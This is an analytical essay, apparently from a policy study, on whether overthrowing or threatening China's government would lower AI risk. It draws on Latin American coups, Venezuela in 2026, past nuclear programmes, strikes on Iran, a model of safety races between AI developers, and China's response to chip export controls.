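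*The Consequences of CIA-Sponsored Regime Change in Latin America* (Absher, Grier and Grier, 2024) compares what happened in five countries after CIA interventions with estimates of how each would have developed without them. The cases are Ecuador in 1963, Brazil, Chile and Bolivia in 1964, and Panama in 1981. Five years after the intervention, income per person was on average 10 percent lower than estimated, measures of free expression, civil liberties and the rule of law were 20 to 35 percent lower, and democracy scores were almost 200 percent lower. Democracy scores can fall by more than 100 percent because the scale runs from −10 to 10.

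Absher and colleagues compared the five countries the CIA targeted with the sites of 25 other coups in the region between 1963 and 1981. The CIA's targets had been richer beforehand, with an average income of $4,109 per person against $3,196, and they had also been freer and more democratic. This makes it harder to attribute their later decline to the CIA choosing countries that were already in trouble.

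Two of the five cases are questionable. In Chile, the CIA helped Eduardo Frei win an election, but he governed democratically and handed power to an elected opponent in 1970. Panama's ruler, Omar Torrijos, died in a plane crash, and nobody has proved that the CIA was involved. With only five countries, two doubtful cases can change the average a lot. The finding is still believable for Brazil and Bolivia, where soldiers overthrew elected presidents and stayed in power for most of the next two decades.

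### The danger of a half-finished transition

A partly democratic successor might be more warlike than the dictatorship it replaced. Mansfield and Snyder's *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002) found that the danger of war rises when an autocracy becomes partly democratic, especially if its government institutions are weak. These countries tend to start the wars themselves. A quick transition to full democracy is much less dangerous.

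Mansfield and Snyder think the cause is nationalism. Politicians suddenly need popular support, and they appeal to nationalism because they lack the established parties and independent newspapers that would help them win support in other ways. Generals and business owners who fear losing their privileges may also claim to be defending the nation. In Germany before the First World War, landowners supported the battleships that industrialists wanted in return for high food tariffs. Nationalist groups then accused the government of being too soft, and the government provoked crises with France over Morocco to win back prestige.

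Such governments also struggle to make believable promises. In July 1914 Germany's chancellor and its top general seemed to want different things, and Austria's chief of staff asked, "Who rules in Berlin?" A new government in Beijing could easily have the same problem. It might sign an agreement to limit AI that its generals, or a nationalist party that expected to win the next election, did not intend to keep.

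The statistical evidence for this theory is weak, however. Narang and Nelson (2009) re-examined the data in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?* and found very few cases in which a country with weak institutions and an incomplete transition fought a war at all. The statistical link depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. This makes the finding a poor basis for predicting what China would do. The mechanism may still be real, since German politics before 1914 does seem to fit it, but nobody knows how often it leads to war.

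Russia after 1991 is a mixed example. Its institutions were weak, and an ultranationalist party came first in the party vote in the December 1993 parliamentary election. From 1994 the army fought a brutal war in Chechnya, within Russia's own borders. But Russia did not invade another country until 2008, when it attacked Georgia. By then Vladimir Putin had undone much of the country's democracy, so the transition to democracy may have been less dangerous than its failure.

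### Venezuela since January 2026

The newest successor government is in Venezuela. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez took over as acting president. The ministries, the courts, the security forces and the ruling party's majority in the legislature all remained in place.

The democratic alternative was the opposition, whose tallies from polling stations showed that its candidate, Edmundo González, had easily won the presidential election of July 2024. President Trump chose to work with Rodríguez anyway, and said that the opposition's main leader, María Corina Machado, lacked the support to govern. His choice closely resembles the preference for a cooperative insider that Fearon describes.

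Rodríguez has cooperated on oil, which Washington seemed to want most. By the end of January, the legislature had rewritten the oil law to give private companies more control. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had described a three-phase plan that left elections until last: stabilization, recovery and then a political transition.

Delcy Rodríguez has promised elections in Venezuela but has not set a date. On 29 October she said a "renewed" electoral authority would organize a vote, and that her knowledge of the Venezuelan state made her the guarantor of democratic change, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) reported that she ruled out holding the vote soon. She also promised guarantees for protesters and a review of court cases, but gave no timetable for either, according to Montero's *Delcy Rodríguez promete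 elecciones en Venezuela, pero no fija fecha*.

In November Rodríguez told *The New Yorker* that she had never wished to take part in elections. Mann (2026) reported in *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* that she answered "I don't know" when asked whether she would run. In December, Lopez (2026) reported in *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start* that she was calling Maduro's capture the start of a transformation and that the presidential vote still had no date. She has now governed for eleven months. Venezuela's constitution lets a vice president stand in for an absent president for 90 days, renewable once, and requires an election within 30 days if the president is permanently absent early in the term.

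So far this fits what Monten and Downes found about removing a leader and keeping the institutions. The new government is more obedient but not yet more democratic. The country also avoided the collapse of the army and the state that often leads to civil war. An intervener who cared only about a foreign AI programme might be quite happy with a similar outcome in China, in which the party stayed in charge, the guards stayed at the laboratories, and a new leader agreed to limits on the programme.

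Rodríguez is under pressure to cooperate with the United States, and a new general secretary in Beijing would face nothing comparable. She saw American forces take her predecessor from his own capital, and her government depends on oil exports that the United States can do a great deal to help or hinder. Eleven months is also too short a time to judge by, since Kabila broke with Rwanda after fourteen.

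### What new governments do with old weapons programmes

A new government's AI policy might depend more on whether it thinks the old programme is worth keeping than on who its allies are or whether it holds elections. The closest comparison is with five governments that faced this choice over nuclear technology, though none of them came to power through foreign-imposed regime change.

| Country | Political change | What happened to the programme |
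|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Majority rule, 1994 | The outgoing government dismantled its six bombs by 1991 |
| Argentina | Civilian rule, 1983 | Renounced nuclear weapons jointly with Brazil in 1990 |
| Brazil | Civilian rule, 1985 | Renounced nuclear weapons in 1990 but kept enriching uranium |
| Russia | Soviet collapse, 1991 | Kept a smaller arsenal and modernized it |
| Iran | Revolution, 1979 | Stopped most work, then restarted it in the mid-1980s |

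South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled soon after he took office in 1989, but didn't announce it until 1993. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had lost most of their military purpose, and giving them up would help end South Africa's isolation. Many people suspect that he also didn't want to leave them to Nelson Mandela's African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election. The new government supported disarmament, but it kept the highly enriched uranium from the bombs and turned down American requests to give it up.

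Argentina and Brazil never built a nuclear bomb, and historians disagree about how badly their generals wanted one. The secret nuclear work continued at first under democracy. Argentina's new president, Raúl Alfonsín, put civilians in charge of the nuclear programme but kept the military's enrichment plant. To reassure each other, Brazil's president visited that plant in 1987 and Alfonsín visited Brazil's in 1988. Both countries renounced nuclear weapons in 1990, almost seven years after Argentina's return to democracy, and in 1991 they created a joint agency whose inspectors check each other's sites. Civilian rule helped because neither president needed the approval of officers who saw the other country as an enemy.

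Boris Yeltsin's government was friendlier to the West than any Russian government had been for decades, but it kept its nuclear weapons. They were cheap compared with the army Russia could no longer afford, and they were its best remaining claim to be a great power. The government agreed to large cuts in the arsenal, but in 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 1997 it began to deploy a new long-range missile, the Topol-M.

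The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that even a leader who wants to stop a programme may fail. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and ordered an end to it. He appointed Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general who had helped run the Soviet chemical weapons programme, to oversee this. Without inspections of the main military laboratories, nobody outside Russia can be sure how fully the order was carried out. A Chinese president who ordered a halt to AI training would also have to rely on people who had spent their careers building AI.

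Iran's revolutionaries rejected almost everything the shah had stood for, including his nuclear programme, which they considered expensive and dependent on foreigners. They stopped work on two German-built reactors at Bushehr, and many of the scientists left the country. Iraq invaded in 1980 and later used chemical weapons. The same government revived the programme in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 it bought centrifuge designs and parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

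In each of these countries, the decision depended heavily on what use leaders thought the programme still had. South Africa's had lost its purpose, and Argentina and Brazil each had less need to keep the option open once the other gave it up. Russia and Iran still had a use for theirs. Of the governments in this section, only West Germany and Japan lost their strategic programmes because foreigners had overthrown the previous regime and foreign armies were present to remove the equipment.

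### A new Chinese government and AI

A successor government in China would probably have more reason to keep AI than any of these governments had to keep a nuclear programme. AI is useful to hospitals, factories and banks as well as to armies, and a government taking over after a political crisis would badly need economic growth. Brazil gave up very little by banning nuclear weapons, because it could keep enriching uranium for power stations and submarines. Separating safe AI from dangerous AI would be harder, since companies use much the same chips and engineers for both.

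If American companies were still racing towards superintelligence, even a democratic president in Beijing could easily conclude, as Yeltsin did about nuclear weapons, that China needed the technology to be taken seriously. Voters might also punish a president who gave it up.

Argentina and Brazil offer a more encouraging example. A new Chinese government that feared foreign plots less might let American inspectors into its data centres if Chinese inspectors could visit American ones. It might also listen more to scientists who want to slow down. But Argentina and Brazil had years to build trust, and a Chinese government that took seven years to agree on limits would probably be too late.

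South Africa's case suggests that officials who expect to lose power may decide they would rather destroy a dangerous technology than hand it to their opponents. Communist leaders who expected to fall might delete their most powerful models for this reason. They might equally use those models to try to stay in power, whereas de Klerk's six atomic bombs would not have helped him do that.

These doubts change the earlier arithmetic considerably. The risk of an AI catastrophe in that example was 12 percent if outsiders left the government alone, 30 percent after a civil war and 5 percent after an orderly succession. The 5 percent figure assumes that the new government handles AI much more carefully. If there is only a 40 percent chance of that, and the new government otherwise carries on like the old one and leaves the risk at 12 percent, the average risk after an orderly succession is 9.2 percent.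 With a 10 percent chance of civil war, a successful attempt then lowers the overall risk from 12 percent to about 11.3 percent, instead of to 7.5 percent. Such an attempt stops reducing the risk once the chance of civil war exceeds about 13 percent, down from 28 percent in the original example.

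## Whether threats to a regime speed up weapons and AI programmes

A threat can change a government's behaviour even if nobody carries it out. If Chinese leaders became convinced that Washington meant to overthrow them, they might race harder for advanced AI to protect themselves. That would raise *F*, the risk after a failed attempt, but it would also raise *L*, the risk of leaving the government alone, because the leaders would be racing harder even if no attempt followed.

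### How a threat could lead to a race

A government that expects an attack may look for a weapon that would make attacking it too dangerous. Lesser deterrents may not be enough. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied when states attacked or seriously considered attacking other countries' nuclear sites between 1941 and 2000, and found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them.

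Until the weapon is ready, an enemy that learns about it has a reason to strike quickly. The government therefore hides the work, spreads it over more sites and keeps foreigners out. It may also skip safety tests, since each month of testing is another month without protection. The plant that made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream drank from. But the American plant at Hanford also released a lot of radioactive material, though the US government was in no danger of being overthrown, so fear for the regime is only one reason for haste.

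A threatened government may also attack first. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, cut off the supply. Japan's leaders could watch their reserves run down, give up their conquests in China or go to war. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor.

The intervener sees its rival hiding more and building faster, so it speeds up too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race, which removes much of the benefit. A race can also continue after the reason for it has gone. Fear of a German atomic bomb led to the Manhattan Project, but when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany didn't have one, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds.

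These responses can interfere with each other. Hidden sites cost more and are harder to run, and a government that scattered its AI chips among bunkers would probably end up with weaker models. Greater secrecy is therefore a more predictable result of a threat than faster progress.

### Why caution pays less when the loser is overthrown

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability that depends partly on luck, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

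A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. If the teams are governments, one that expects to keep half of what it values after a rival's victory has an *e* of 0.5. A government that expects the winner to overthrow it, and cares only about staying in power, has an *e* of 1, so losing the race is as bad for it as a disaster.

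Assume that capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1, and that neither government knows its own or its rival's. If one of them lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the benefit is 0.01 × *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra 1 percent chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, or 0.01 × ½. The two balance when *s* = 1/(2*e*), which gives these results:

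| What the loser keeps | *e* | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what it values | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

Even if only one government is afraid, both can become less careful. If the frightened government has an *e* of 1 and the other has an *e* of 0.5, the same trade-off leads the frightened one to choose a safety level of about 0.68. The other would have been perfectly careful against a relaxed rival, but now drops to about 0.78 to keep up. The chance of disaster is then about 28 percent. A country that threatens to overthrow its rival can therefore become less careful with its own AI.

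These numbers depend on how much a team gains by cutting corners. If capabilities varied between 0 and 2, skill would matter more than risk-taking, and both governments would choose full safety even with an *e* of 1. The teams in the model also can't drop out or make a deal. A threat combined with a believable promise might persuade a government to leave the race, as people who favour coercion hope.

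Secrecy can lower the risk of disaster in the model. When *e* is 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if both governments know exactly how capable each of them is, because a narrow leader then knows how closely the other is following. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes, hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to hold each other to a slower pace.

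Some experimental evidence suggests that losing makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment involved no threat of overthrow, so it is better evidence about the effect of falling behind than about the effect of a regime's fear of losing power.

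### Cuba, 1961–1962

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. That November President Kennedy approved Operation Mongoose, a campaign of sabotage and propaganda. Its head, Edward Lansdale, planned for it to end with a revolt in October 1962. The CIA was also trying to kill Castro, and a Senate committee later found evidence of at least eight plots between 1960 and 1965.

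In May 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. American spy planes photographed them in October, the month Lansdale had hoped Castro would fall.

Field gives the simplest explanation, that the Soviet Union wanted to prevent another invasion of Cuba. Khrushchev gave much the same reason in his memoirs, but added that the missiles would help even up the balance of power. The United States had far more warheads that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had that could reach the United States, and it had missiles in Turkey. Moscow sent about 40,000 troops and short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invading force, which fits a plan to defend the island. But the troops alone would have made an invasion very risky, and protecting Cuba didn't require missiles that could hit Washington.

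Castro later said he accepted the missiles mainly to strengthen the Soviet bloc and wouldn't have wanted them just for Cuba's defence. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said decades afterwards that in the Cubans' position he would have expected an invasion too. Both motives probably mattered. The imbalance in nuclear weapons gave Khrushchev a reason to want missiles near the United States, and the attempts to overthrow Castro gave him a willing host and a justification. Cuba had been moving towards Moscow since 1960 and might have become its ally anyway, but it is much harder to imagine the missiles being sent there without the Bay of Pigs.

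On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy suggesting that the Soviet forces would not be needed if the United States promised not to invade. Kennedy agreed the next day, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. The pledge was not his only reason, since he also feared a nuclear war, but it let him say that he had achieved something.

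Castro refused to let inspectors in, so the United States did not give the formal guarantee against invasion that it had offered. American-backed sabotage resumed in 1963, and on the day of Kennedy's assassination a CIA officer in Paris offered a poison pen to a Cuban who had agreed to kill Castro. Still, the United States has not invaded Cuba, and the Soviet Union never put the missiles back. A narrow promise about the worst threat, invasion, was enough to get the most dangerous weapons removed, even though the two governments went on trying to harm each other.

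### Libya's disarmament and its lessons

Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, less than eight years before NATO's bombing helped rebels overthrow him.

Within days of the first bombs falling on Libya, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression" in which Washington had used sweet words about security and better relations to get the country to disarm. This account comes from *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense* in Workers World, an American communist newspaper that sympathizes with North Korea. PRI (2011), the American public radio organization, quoted another translation, "an invasion tactic". The think tank CFR reported that the spokesman also said having one's own strength was the only way to keep the peace. After a later nuclear test, North Korea's state news agency said that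 countries that gave up their programmes halfway had suffered "tragic consequences", according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, made a similar point in March 2011. He said Gaddafi had shipped his nuclear equipment to the West, and he invited Iranians to compare Libya's position with their own.

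It is less clear that Libya changed what either country did. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. Iran accepted strict limits in 2015 despite Khamenei's remark, though unlike Gaddafi it kept thousands of centrifuges. Both governments would have had reason to cite Libya even if it had no effect on them, because it helped justify their expensive nuclear programmes. The example did make diplomacy harder. When John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, recommended a "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Pyongyang threatened to cancel its leader's first meeting with Trump.

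Libya is also evidence that threats can work. Gaddafi's officials approached Britain about a deal in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the programme hard to deny. But Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, when nobody was preparing to invade, and it badly wanted an end to sanctions. The political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock concluded that force and diplomacy worked together, and that it helped that Washington wanted Gaddafi to change his policies, not give up power.

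Keeping his nuclear programme probably wouldn't have saved Gaddafi any time soon, because much of the equipment was still in crates and Libya was a long way from a bomb. But leaders elsewhere saw that he had disarmed, received assurances and then died at the hands of rebels with Western air support. A dictator who worries about rebellions is unlikely to be reassured when American officials explain that the 2011 rebellion was a separate matter from disarmament.

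### Osirak and other attacks on nuclear sites

Attacks on nuclear sites allow a more direct test, since the attacker often wants only to delay the programme. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a new, secret nuclear weapons programme but also forced Iraq to use a harder and slower technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but Iraq was still on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons when the Gulf War interrupted it ten years later.

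Braut-Hegghammer adds in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq had intended to use Osirak to gain expertise, not to produce plutonium for bombs. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter also doubts that the raid substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor wasn't well equipped to make plutonium.

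Defenders of the raid think this understates its effect. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that attacks set Iraq and Syria back by much longer than the physical damage can explain. One reason may be that suppliers became nervous. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) points out that France had been helping Iraq but refused to continue after the raid. Saddam Hussein was also at war with Iran and might have wanted a bomb regardless. The raid probably closed off one slow path to a weapon and made Saddam much more determined to find another.

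Syria is a better example for people who favour preventive attacks. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. In 2014 the Islamic State captured much of the surrounding region, where an intact reactor would have been a serious danger.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the programmes only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is when attacks are hardest to justify under international law. Sabotage under MAIM would have the same problem, because an attack on an AI project would be most effective early on, when there is the least evidence to justify it.

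Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has only just started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild sooner and has more officials and scientists who want to, so an attack may speed up its programme. She offers this as a plausible but unproven hypothesis. If it is right, an attack may speed up China's AI programme, because China already trains its own leading models and bombing a data centre would leave nearly all of its expertise intact.

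### Sabotage in Iran

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet malware in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It targeted Iran, making centrifuges at Natanz speed up and slow down until they broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Iran replaced about 1,000 machines around the end of 2009, but it had plenty of others, and its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years.

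There is little sign that Stuxnet made Iran hurry towards a bomb, but Iran did build up its own hacking forces. In 2012, malware that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. A state that sabotages a rival's AI training may likewise provoke attacks on its own data centres.

Later attacks had a clearer effect on the nuclear work. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. Within days parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and threatened to restrict inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran said it would enrich uranium to 60 percent. It blamed Israel for both attacks and presented the higher enrichment as its response to the second. Iran also wanted more leverage in talks on reviving the 2015 deal,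 so it might have taken a similar step later without the attacks. Still, this is one of the best-documented cases of sabotage speeding up part of a programme.

### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still believed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, according to Just Security, a national security law site, but Israeli officials thought Iran had decided to speed up. The Israeli and American bombing that June put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to a think tank's analysis reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

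The 2025 strikes somewhat delayed Iran's ability to build a bomb. Before them, American intelligence estimated that Iran could build one in three to six months, according to JNS (2026), an American-based Jewish news agency. The strikes raised that estimate to as much as a year, and Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reported in May that two months of the new war had not changed it. In written testimony in March 2026, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Iran had made no effort to restore its enrichment capability, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). Lawfare, another legal site, suggests that the 2025 strikes may also have discouraged other countries from seeking a bomb.

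Outsiders lost a lot of information in exchange. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

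The uranium enriched to 60 percent is more worrying. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms on the day the bombing started, but the agency can't say how much there is now or where it is. In February it told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where some of the uranium had been stored.

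Iran kept some contact with the IAEA after the first attacks. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. But in September the two sides agreed on how inspections might resume, and Iran let inspectors into several unbombed sites until late that year, according to FDD (2026), a hawkish think tank in Washington. In November the IAEA's board passed a resolution critical of Iran, and Iran formally ended the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in early June 2026. As of September, they had not visited any other declared site since then, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint Western statement published by the UK government.

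Iran says normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). The Western governments reply that the IAEA sees no technical or safety reason for keeping inspectors out, and on 19 November they again accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's secrecy began before the bombing, since it had stopped allowing the broadest kind of inspection in February 2021. But a government whose declared sites have just been bombed has an obvious reason not to tell anyone where its uranium is.

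Iranian politicians are also arguing about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In September a member of parliament proposed leaving it. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that higher officials had ruled this out and that Iran should leave only once it had a weapon. By mid-November a senior legislator was calling withdrawal a serious national demand, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate among people in power and in wider society. On 23 November the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il reported that the head of parliament's security committee said members were ready to pass a withdrawal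 law urgently.

The strikes have so far left Iran with a smaller nuclear programme that outsiders can hardly see. Iran's hardline new leaders may want a bomb and could be rushing to build one, but nobody has shown that they are. Losing inspections would be even more serious for AI, because inspectors who return to Iran will know how much uranium to look for, while an old count of chips would soon be a poor guide to a hidden AI project.

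### China under export controls

Chinese leaders have reacted to threats of this kind before. Mao Zedong decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, and the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai attribute the decision largely to American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the first Taiwan Strait crisis. The United States later considered attacking the programme. From 1964 China also moved a large part of its heavy and military industry to remote inland areas so that it might survive an American or Soviet attack. This policy, known as the "Third Front", was enormously wasteful and left the country poorer than it might have been.

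The best evidence about AI comes from American export controls, although these target an industry and don't directly threaten the Communist Party's rule. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. In May 2024 China set up its third state chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told senior party leaders that China had to master advanced chips and basic software and become self-reliant in AI.

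This policy predates the controls. The first chip fund dates from 2014, and a plan published in 2015 called for China to make most of its own core components. But companies such as Alibaba had little reason to buy second-rate Chinese chips while they could get Nvidia's best. The controls gave them a reason, and gave officials who wanted self-sufficiency a strong argument.

The export controls have also held China back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. According to a projection that Anthropic cites, Huawei still produces only a tiny fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. China is therefore trying harder but probably getting less computing power than it would have without the controls, at least for now. This is similar to what happened in Iraq after Osirak, and the verdict on the controls depends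 on whether one judges them by China's effort alone or by its output.

Fear of sabotage has affected some purchases. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with export controls. About two weeks later China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chips contained back doors. American legislators had proposed tracking the location of exported chips, and the regulator was also worried that someone could shut the chips down remotely. Nvidia denied building in any such feature, but officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. They may also have wanted to protect Huawei's sales. Whatever their motive, the suspicion is bad for arms control, because an AI agreement might need chips that report their location.

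There is also some evidence of greater secrecy. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase such secrecy and make it harder for the public to debate the risks. But Chinese companies still publish the weights of their best-known models, which a frightened government would not allow if it regarded them as secret weapons. If the companies stopped soon after a foreign operation came to light, that would be much stronger evidence.

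*AI-tocracy*, the most careful study linking fear for the regime to AI spending, examines facial recognition bought after domestic unrest. It doesn't show that a foreign threat would make China train larger models or train them sooner. The state security minister's article in September connects AI with foreign subversion, but it expresses worries and doesn't set out spending.

No published evidence shows that Chinese laboratories have cut safety work because the party fears for its survival. Their poor record on publishing safety tests has simpler explanations, such as competition for customers and a shortage of computing power. The American response to China is easier to document. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 alarmed Washington, and the White House called the AI plan it published that July "Winning the Race". American companies regularly cite China when they argue against rules that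 might slow them. They would probably make that argument more often if China began hiding its best models.
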